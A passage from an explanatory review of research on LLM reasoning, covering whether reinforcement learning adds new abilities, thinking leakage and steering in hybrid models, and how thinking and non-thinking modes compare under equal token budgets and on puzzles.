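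In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
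| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems quadrupled, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell slightly. However, with three of the five other algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, pass@256 on the new problems matched the base model's or slightly exceeded it. The gain in pass@256 was at most 0.6 points, while pass@1 more than doubled.

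The two models also mostly solved the same problems. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's count, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a model with 1,024 attempts will get some right by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains behind the right answers to the hardest AIME problems. After excluding one ambiguous case, they judged at least one of the base model's chains to be valid for five of the six remaining problems.

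One of the published chains shows how difficult this is to judge. The problem gives the numbers of residents who own various things and asks how many own all four. The base model gets a negative number of people, rejects this as impossible, and starts again, so it was checking its work without any reinforcement learning. On its last try, it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805, also 100 too low. The two mistakes cancel, so its answer of 73 is right. The programming results follow the same pattern as the maths results and are better evidence, because a program with such mistakes would rarely pass all its tests.

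*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training corrected its answers to 29 GSM8K problems, and the base model could solve each of them within 64 attempts. The base model already solved these problems fairly often, though. Its most likely answer to each was wrong, but 23.5% of its randomly sampled answers were right.

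### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Distillation seems to work differently. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the version DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The distilled model was well ahead at every k they tried, so they conclude that it had learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* has a cleaner comparison because both methods start from the same version of Qwen3-8B. These are its AIME'24 scores:

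| Training | One attempt | At least one of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 90.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 |
| Distillation from a larger model | 74.4 | 93.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 12.6 points and did not change pass@64, as this view predicts. But the starting model could already solve 27 of the 30 problems, so any method could add at most three, and distillation added one. The starting model had also learned to imitate larger models' long chains beforehand, so the table doesn't show what it could do after pretraining alone.

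Reinforcement learning and distillation might differ because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model has written. If all of its attempts at a problem fail, it has no successful example to learn from. In distillation, a stronger model provides text that the student might never have produced.

### Does longer training add new solutions?

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 project that continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL's developers argue that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that its base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling.

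*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this reply by tracking individual problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, both among maths problems like those in training and in a separate benchmark. An even larger number stopped being solvable, so the overall pass@256 score did not show the gain.

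Chance may explain part of this movement. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some problems would count as solvable in one test of the same model but not in another. A second experiment in the paper avoids this difficulty. Training only on questions that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, so either the experiment used a different algorithm or the model later got some of these questions right.

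Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that had gone through reinforcement learning. All of them started from models that already wrote long chains. Yang divided each model's change in pass@1 into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from giving an answer before the tokens run out, and *reliability* is the gain from being right more often once there is an answer. *Reach* covers problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count with the two models swapped.

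To illustrate the first two parts with invented numbers, suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. Finishing more answers accounts for (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.55, or 16.5 points of the 19.5-point gain, and reliability accounts for 0.6 × (0.55 − 0.5), or 3 points, but the score alone would make this look like a large improvement in reasoning.

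Yang measured each model at the token limit used in its own training. Four of the starting models often reached that limit before finishing. On physics problems, reinforcement learning raised their scores by an average of 7.8 points through finishing and 0.2 through reliability. The other 16 starting models nearly always finished, and on the same problems they gained an average of 0.2 points through finishing and 3.2 through reliability. Reach accounted for at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets.

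Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. He checked 121 of them in detail:

| What the check found | Problems |
|---|---|
| The starting model solved it within 56 more attempts | 87 |
| The trained model's advantage disappeared with new samples | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The trained model had solved real physics that the other hadn't | 3 |

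Two of the remaining 23 problems also held up, which makes five out of 144.

Yang also looked at problems that the starting model got right only some of the time, using language models to compare right and wrong answers and identify 26 steps that had made the difference. All 26 appeared somewhere in the starting model's answers. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step in its wrong answers but hadn't followed it through. This fits the view that training mainly makes existing ability more reliable.

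The 20 models include ProRL v2, a later version of the project that set out to show the opposite. Its whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing its answers. But Yang's definition of reach is strict, because it excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. If those problems also count as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach rises to 6.7 points. Yang also used eight attempts, far fewer than Yue and colleagues, though his further sampling makes up for this on the problems he checked.

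Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it could produce almost any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but their base models already found correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts, depending on the test, which they consider a practical number. A model that goes from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two has become more useful, even if it could already produce the solution.

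Experiments with models trained from scratch can make the question more precise, because the researchers know everything the model has seen. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a model pretrained only on problems that take 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then varied the reinforcement learning data and tested the model on problems with up to 20 operations. The base model could solve almost none of the longest problems. They report that under some conditions the model learned to combine familiar operations in new ways. On this evidence, reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve, but released models show little of this.

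### Reflection in the non-thinking mode

If training mainly changes how readily a model uses an ability, turning thinking off should leave that ability in place. Some of the reasoning behaviour also remains with thinking off, an effect called thinking leakage.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* compares Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. It counts "reflection words", such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", over all answers.

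| Test | Qwen2.5 tokens | Qwen3 tokens, thinking off | Qwen2.5 reflection words | Qwen3 reflection words, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 703 | 958 | 0 | 646 |
| AIME'24 | 1,729 | 4,062 | 0 | 184 |
| GPQA | 775 | 1,365 | 0 | 616 |

Qwen3 wrote more than the older model on every test, used words that the older model never used, and was 17 to 23 points more accurate. However, its 646 reflection words on MATH-500 in non-thinking mode are less than 1% of the 83,703 it produced in thinking mode. A judge model found "implicit reasoning" in at least 92% of the non-thinking answers from three Qwen3 models, but that label covers any written reasoning outside the thinking block, including the ordinary short chain of thought that the sample prompt instructs the model to write.

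The two models also differ in much more than their modes. A better comparison in the same paper uses three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on 80,000 examples: one on thinking examples, one on non-thinking examples, and one on a mixture. In non-thinking mode, the mixed copy scored 77.4% on MATH-500 with an average of 2,971 tokens, while the copy trained only on non-thinking examples scored 53.1% with 430. The mixed copy also wrote 64,622 reflection words and the other wrote none, so the mixed copy had learned to reason in its answers. On AIME'24, it wrote only 854 tokens per answer and a single reflection word in the whole test, so how much reasoning leaks into non-thinking answers depends on the questions as well as the training.

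With 20,000 examples, training on thinking examples first and mixing in non-thinking examples later cut the average non-thinking answer on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. Qwen3's training followed this order, which may be why it leaks so much less reasoning into its non-thinking answers than the mixed copy does.

In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the modes by changing the network. Each transformer layer combines attention with a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They gave every layer two feed-forward parts, one for each mode, and left the rest shared. The flag in the prompt determines which feed-forward part the model uses for the whole reply.

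They compared this design with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. These are the results on AIME'24 in non-thinking mode:

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 63.3 | 9,932 | 2.06 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.3 | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Separate feed-forward parts | 44.7 | 4,101 | 0.35 |

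With separate parts, the model wrote half as much as with ordinary fine-tuning and was more accurate. Its thinking mode scored about 60% with either method. Some interference between the modes therefore seems to come from shared weights.

But the first row makes it harder to say how a non-thinking model should behave. Qwen3-4B-Instruct has no thinking block, yet it writes almost 10,000 tokens per AIME problem, reflects in its answers and does much better than either fine-tuned version. Instruct models from 2024 answer briefly because of how their developers trained them, so a long answer from a non-thinking model is a fault only if the user wanted a short one.

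### Finding the direction between the modes

Counting words can show that leakage occurs, but not whether it improves the answers. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested whether it does by changing the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, another hybrid model, on 120 problems from four maths competitions, with 16 answers per problem.

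They recorded the activations at layer 20 while a model answered in thinking mode and averaged them over all tokens and problems. They did the same for non-thinking mode and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average in thinking mode − average in non-thinking mode

The result, v, is a list of several thousand numbers that points from one mode to the other. Liu and Honavar could then place any version of the model on a scale with the original non-thinking mode at 0 and the original thinking mode at 1.

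Next, they trained the models further in non-thinking mode only, using GRPO, fine-tuning on another model's long solutions, or self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher. The more a model's non-thinking accuracy improved, the further its activations tended to move towards thinking mode. In Qwen3-8B, 500 steps of GRPO shrank the distance between the modes by more than half, and almost all of the movement was in the non-thinking activations.

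### Adding the direction

A correlation like this could arise even if the movement did nothing for accuracy. So Liu and Honavar took the original models, left their weights alone, and added a multiple of v to the activations at layer 20 for every token the model wrote. This technique is called steering. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words per 1,000 tokens |
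|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | 17.8 | 4,268 | 3.1 |
| Non-thinking + 0.5 v | 23.1 | 4,940 | 5.6 |
| Non-thinking + 1 v | 33.5 | 6,850 | 10.3 |
| Non-thinking + 1.5 v | 43.5 | 10,773 | 15.3 |
| Non-thinking + 2 v | 45.1 | 14,587 | 17.8 |
| Non-thinking after GRPO, no steering | 47.2 | 9,293 | 11.9 |
| Thinking | 55.7 | 17,782 | 18.3 |

The strongest steering raised the score from 17.8 to 45.1, closing 72% of the gap between the two modes (17.8 and 55.7). The best results for the other two models were 68% and 70%. Steering required no training, so the ability to do better must already have been in the weights.

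Steering switches long reasoning back on, and the model writes that reasoning in its answer, so the steered answers are more than three times as long as the originals. The model still has to reason in text to get the benefit, which fits the theoretical argument that a single pass through the layers can do only a limited amount of computation.

As a control, Liu and Honavar built a second direction from only the clean solutions that the model writes after its thinking block. Adding this direction made Qwen3-8B's answers half as long and slightly less accurate. The answers had the style of a finished solution but lacked the exploration that normally leads to one.

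GRPO also did more than turn thinking back on. With 1.25 v, a setting not in the table, the original model scored 37.4% and used 8,603 tokens per answer. The trained model scored almost 10 percentage points higher with only slightly longer answers. Its training had capped answers at 8,192 tokens, so the model had probably learned to reason more concisely.

### Taking it away again

To find out how much the trained models relied on this movement, Liu and Honavar reversed it. They measured how far training had moved each model along v and subtracted exactly that amount while the model answered. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

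| Training in non-thinking mode | Before training | After training | With the movement removed | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17.8 | 47.2 | 34.9 | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on long solutions | 17.8 | 41.7 | 26.7 | 63% |
| Self-distillation | 17.8 | 33.1 | 21.0 | 79% |

Across all three models, the share lost ranged from 42% to 79% in nine of the 15 trained versions tested. Four others gained too little from training, if anything, to calculate a share. The last two became worse and moved away from thinking mode.

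Reversing the movement of those last two meant pushing them towards thinking mode, and their accuracy rose by 1.7 points each. If steering simply damaged the models, their accuracy should have fallen as well. Subtracting a random direction also had little effect on the best trained versions.

Removing the movement did some damage to the self-distilled Qwen3-8B. The share of its answers that got stuck in repetition rose from 4.8% to 28.2%, so the 79% is probably too high. Liu and Honavar found that most of the loss remained when they counted only answers that ended normally, but the accuracies they give for this check are close to those of the best GRPO versions, where repetition stayed below 7%.

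The experiments are strong evidence that training a hybrid model in non-thinking mode improves its results partly by making it think again. A developer who reports a better non-thinking mode may have built a model that thinks without a thinking block. The rest of the gain isn't necessarily new ability. Some of it may be leakage that a single direction misses, as Liu and Honavar acknowledge, and the remainder could come from shorter reasoning, better formatting or something else. They tested only small models on competition maths, where long reasoning helps most.

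The results also don't show where the ability came from. The "base" models in this study are finished hybrid models whose developers had already trained them to write long chains, so steering can recover ability that this training added. Testing whether pretraining alone would have been enough requires a model that has never had reasoning training.

### Knowing how and learning when

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. They tried to make each base model reason like its partner without changing the base model's weights.

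The researchers first used the reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its chains into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they then found a direction that made the base model write that kind of step. Finally, they ran both models together, with the base model writing the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have continued differently, the software used that model's activations to identify the kind of step and steered the base model in the corresponding direction.

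The results depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. Four pairs came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models. For these, steering closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy on average. For four distilled models, it closed about 11%. These are the MATH-500 scores for two pairs that both start from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's own score |
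|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

In the reinforcement learning pairs, the software steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. In two of these pairs, steering towards randomly chosen categories cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models can already carry out the steps, and that they learn when to use each one through reinforcement learning.

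Small gaps and easy problems somewhat inflate the 76% average. For the 0.5-billion-parameter pair, the gap on MATH-500 was only 9 points, and steering closed 95% of it. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter pairs, steering closed about 90% of the gap on GSM8K but only 50% to 60% on MATH-500. Some of the recovered accuracy may also have little to do with reasoning, since *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training runs mostly improve a model's formatting.

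A larger problem is that the base model depends on its partner, which reads the text as it is written and chooses every intervention. The directions also come from training on the partner's text. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out a check when something else triggers one. For a person solving an olympiad problem, knowing when to check and when to give up on an approach is a large part of the skill. If reinforcement learning teaches a model this, it adds something important, even if the model could already do the individual steps.

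The contrast with distillation may be the more important result, because two other kinds of evidence support it. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, only the distilled model stayed ahead of its base model at large k, and in Qwen's comparison only distillation raised pass@64. Venhoff and colleagues point out that the poor recovery for distilled models could still be a failure of the steering method. But if the contrast is real, this view fits models trained mainly by reinforcement learning much better than the small Qwen3 models, which learned their long chains from a larger teacher.

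## Which mode wins under the same token limit

A model in thinking mode may beat the same model in non-thinking mode because it checks its work and tries other approaches, or only because it writes several times as many tokens. Comparing one long answer with one short answer can't separate these explanations, so a fairer test gives non-thinking mode several attempts that together use as many tokens as the long answer.

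The four views lead to different predictions. If longer reasoning is better reasoning, one long chain should win on hard problems, because each step can build on the last, while each new short attempt has to start over. If most of the extra length is waste, short attempts should win, because they use those tokens for new tries. If long reasoning draws on ability the model already had, a few short attempts should usually include a right answer, and the difficulty is identifying it. The view that the written steps are not the reasoning leads to no firm prediction, because it is about what the text means.

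### A bound from published scores

In one case, published scores are enough for a rough answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens per AIME'24 problem with thinking off and 11,395 with it on, and scored 24.0% and 63.3%. Three short answers therefore cost 12,186 tokens, slightly more than one long answer. Suppose a perfect checker picks out a right answer whenever one of the three is right. If all problems were equally hard, it would succeed on

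1 − (1 − 0.24)³ = 1 − 0.76³ ≈ 56%

of them, which is still about seven points below a single long answer with no checker.

The problems aren't equally hard, but that can only lower the 56%. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 48% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is still 24%, but three attempts now solve 1 − 0.52³ = 86% of the first half and none of the second, or 43% overall. If it always solved 24% of the problems and never solved the rest, the extra attempts would add nothing. (In mathematical terms, 1 − (1 − p)³ is concave in p, so its average over the problems can't exceed its value at the average p.)

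So the long mode probably wins on AIME for this model, though seven points are only about two of the exam's 30 problems. The same calculation for the other tests in that paper shows where the bound stops being useful:

| Test | Short answers for about the price of one long answer | Most a perfect checker could get | One long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 3 | 56% | 63.3% |
| GPQA | 5 | 96% | 59.1% |
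| MATH-500 | 4 | 99.9% | 92.8% |

On GPQA, five random guesses would include the right option 76% of the time, so a bound of 96% is almost no evidence of how well a real selection method would do.

### Many answers with the thinking skipped

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) gave the short mode many more attempts. Their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, has no official non-thinking mode, so they made it skip its long chain by filling the thinking block with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and letting it continue from there. This method, which they call NoThinking, produces a short chain of thought.

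The tests covered four sets of competition maths problems, the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, and two sets of theorems, MiniF2F and ProofNet. The model had to prove the theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

With no token limit, NoThinking used a half to a fifth as many tokens as thinking. It matched thinking on the theorems from the first attempt. On the other tests it started behind but caught up by pass@16 or pass@64, depending on the test. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size stayed well behind both modes on AIME and LiveCodeBench. The short answers therefore seem to benefit from the model's training on long chains.

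Ma and colleagues then limited the number of tokens using budget forcing, a method from Muennighoff and colleagues that makes the model answer when its tokens run out. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems from an easier contest than AIME, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking scored 28.9%. Below roughly 3,000 tokens, NoThinking led on the maths tests for any number of attempts. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking did better with a single attempt, but NoThinking did better with two or more. LiveCodeBench was an exception, probably because skipping the thinking block hardly shortened the replies there.

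A 700-token limit cuts off most long chains well before they finish, so the test compares finished solutions with unfinished ones. That comparison is relevant to anyone limited to 700 tokens, but it doesn't show how well the long mode uses its tokens when it has enough of them.

To turn many attempts into one answer, the team tried three methods. One was a majority vote. Another took the answer in which the model was most confident, judged by how strongly its predictions favoured particular tokens. The third was a vote in which more confident answers counted for more. The table also gives the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right:

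| Test | Token limit per attempt | Mode | At least one right | Majority vote | Most confident | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | Thinking | 73.3 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | NoThinking | 77.3 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | Thinking | 40.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | NoThinking | 53.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | Thinking | 92.5 | 77.5 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
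| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | NoThinking | 95.0 | 77.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 |

With the weighted vote, NoThinking leads by one problem on each AIME exam and by three on AMC 2023. The gap between finding a right answer and selecting it is larger. On AIME 2024, NoThinking found a right answer to 77.3% of the problems, but the best selection method chose a right answer for 50.0%. The most confident answer was right 20% of the time. A set of short attempts often includes a right answer, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but a model without a checker loses much of that advantage.

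NoThinking also did well against thinking with no limit. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of olympiad problems, the weighted vote with a limit of 3,000 tokens per attempt scored 55.8%, while a single unlimited thinking answer scored 54.1% and took nine times as long. But a weighted vote over thinking answers with the same 3,000-token limit scored 58.5%. (An equal limit isn't quite equal use, since NoThinking answers more often end before they reach it.)

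The ninefold saving is in waiting time, because all the attempts run at once and the user waits only for the slowest. A vote over 16 answers of up to 3,000 tokens each can use 48,000 tokens in total, probably far more than one long chain. It therefore isn't a win under the same token limit, though a company with idle processors may not mind.

On the theorems it was. These are the totals over each whole set, with Lean picking out the valid proofs:

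| Test | Mode | Theorems proved | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | One unlimited thinking answer | 34.8% | 744,000 |
| MiniF2F | Several NoThinking answers | 36.4% | 190,000 |
| ProofNet | One unlimited thinking answer | 5.5% | 605,000 |
| ProofNet | Several NoThinking answers | 6.9% | 146,000 |

This is good evidence for the short mode where a reliable checker exists. But the theorems are unusual, because thinking barely helped on them even with a single attempt. As with the mazes, the model can work out the problem while writing the answer.

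*AdaptThink* (2025) similarly finds that thinking brings notable gains over an empty thinking block only on challenging problems, so it uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to skip thinking. Hassid and colleagues' short-m@k also reduces the compute needed for parallel answers, but it keeps the model in thinking mode.

### Puzzles of adjustable difficulty

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* because maths tests can't be made harder in even steps. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. R1 and V3 share a base model but had different training afterwards, so they differ in more than answer length.

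Given the same total number of tokens, the thinking and non-thinking models had similar pass@k on MATH-500, but the thinking models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. Harder problems might explain the growing gap, although people found the 2025 exam easier than the 2024 one. Another possible explanation is that the older problems were in the training data, which would have helped the non-thinking models.

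The four puzzles have simple rules, and a program can check each move:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The model moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers, n of each, swap sides along a row with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** A small boat has to carry n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
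- **Blocks World.** The model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 answers per puzzle size. On the easiest puzzles, the non-thinking models matched or beat the thinking models while using fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the thinking models scored higher. On the hardest puzzles, both scored zero at every token budget.

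The middle range matters most for the comparison, and there the thinking models led even on pass@k at equal total tokens, which assumes a perfect checker for the short mode's attempts. Within the budgets tested, more short attempts didn't make up the difference. This agrees with the bound for Qwen3-8B on AIME and is evidence against the idea that a few short attempts would contain the same solutions.

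The paper became famous for showing that the thinking models' accuracy fell to zero on the hardest puzzles. As the puzzles got harder, these models wrote longer chains at first, but they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy reached zero, although they were mostly far below their token limits. On easy puzzles, Claude's chains often reached the right solution early and then went on to wrong ones. On medium puzzles they tended to reach it late, and on the hardest they never did.

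Even giving the models an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't change the point at which their accuracy collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments had measured something else. River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, yet the original scoring counted them as failures by the model.

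Lawsen also estimated that writing out a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10 tokens per move. Twelve disks therefore need about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks about 82,000, which is over the limit of 64,000. In the few trials he ran asking for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their finding that performance collapses, because the collapse starts at much smaller sizes. An eight-disk Hanoi puzzle takes 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the token limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short anyway. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

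Output limits can't explain the wrong moves, which came early. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023. In River Crossing with three pairs, it came as early as move 4 of 11. The programs are also weak evidence of reasoning, since code for the Tower of Hanoi is standard and the models have probably seen it many times. The revised paper makes the stronger case about output limits, but Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles.

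Its claim about algorithms is weaker because the algorithm the researchers supplied for Checker Jumping tries possible moves in turn and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search, so failing doesn't show that the model can't carry out a known solution.

### Small errors over many moves

Accuracy can also collapse suddenly with a constant error rate per move, because each added disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves the puzzle with six disks (63 moves) 53% of the time, with seven disks 28%, with eight 8%, and with nine less than 1%.

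Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested a more careful version of this idea on DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. They asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and supplied a rule that determines which disk to move each time. They also scrambled the disks' labels so a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still fell steeply as c grew.

The simple formula with independent errors fitted their data badly. They assume instead that small imprecisions in a model's attention add up over the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For q = 2, the formula reduces to

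accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

If r were 0.0001, an invented value, accuracy would be 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. As the number of moves grows, accuracy stays near 100% at first and then drops quickly, even though the way the model works hasn't changed.

The formula fitted most of Raju and Netrapalli's eight tasks well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted once the prompt made the model follow one fixed method. They take the Hanoi result as evidence of accumulated errors rather than a failure of reasoning. The good fit shows that a steep drop in accuracy alone isn't evidence of a barrier, though with two free parameters it doesn't prove that accumulated errors cause the drop.

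Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens, and it still collapsed. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the errors in Raju and Netrapalli's model come from imprecision inside the network, which would remain.

### Later reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, so the length of a single reply wasn't the main obstacle. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

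The River Crossing results were very different when the tests used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, in up to 200 moves, but struggled with five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, one pair can ferry all the others across, so adding pairs only repeats the same pattern. With five pairs and three seats, very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

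In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave the models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and requested each move separately, with only the current position in the request. The models made almost no errors on most moves. At a few positions, though, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, and voting among several answers didn't help because the same wrong move kept winning. To fix this, when the answers for a move disagreed, the software asked for the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before, then took a new vote on the disputed move.

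With this method, Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved Checker Jumping with 16 checkers of each colour, which takes 288 moves, in 60% of runs. GPT-5.2, at low effort, solved it with 17 of each, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The models in *The Illusion of Thinking* had collapsed on the same puzzle at around 24 moves.

Many short requests can therefore succeed where one long chain fails, but they take a lot of compute. At the size Qwen solved, the method needs at least 16 answers per move, or more than 4,600 requests for the whole puzzle. Each request starts from the result of the last, so the requests aren't independent attempts. The system keeps the long sequence of dependent steps and discards only the text around it.

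Newer models that write a whole solution at once still show sharp drops in accuracy. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once puzzles passed a certain size, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. They argue that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. But the formula they give for compounding errors predicts an abrupt drop in Tower of Hanoi even for a model that follows the right algorithm and makes occasional mistakes.

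None of these reruns compares thinking with non-thinking on the same puzzles. They help explain why long chains fail on the hardest puzzles, where both modes score zero, but they don't change the results for easy and medium puzzles.

### When a limit interrupts a chain

Under a tight limit, the long mode often has no finished answer. Studies disagree about whether the unfinished reasoning is still worth something.

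Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, found that a truncated chain of thought can be worse than no reasoning. They measured how many tokens GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 normally used on maths problems, then cut the limit to between 10% and 70% of that. At 10%, three of the four models did better when told to answer without reasoning than with a truncated chain. Gemini scored 67% without reasoning and 17% with the truncated chain. At 50%, DeepSeek scored 53% without reasoning and 17% with the truncated chain. Only Grok did better with the chain, scoring 83% at the 10% limit.

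Many truncated replies may have ended before giving an answer, since Su and colleagues describe no step that closes the reasoning and asks for one. That would be a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that an incomplete chain misleads the model. The token limits were also unequal, because each was a share of what that kind of reply normally used. Half of a long chain could be thousands of tokens, and half of a direct answer only a few. The ban on reasoning was also just an instruction in the prompt, and Gemini's score of 67% on AIME problems suggests that it may still have been reasoning somewhere.

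Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, did close the thinking block at the cut, and then measured which answer option the model thought most likely. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
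| No limit | 76.8% |

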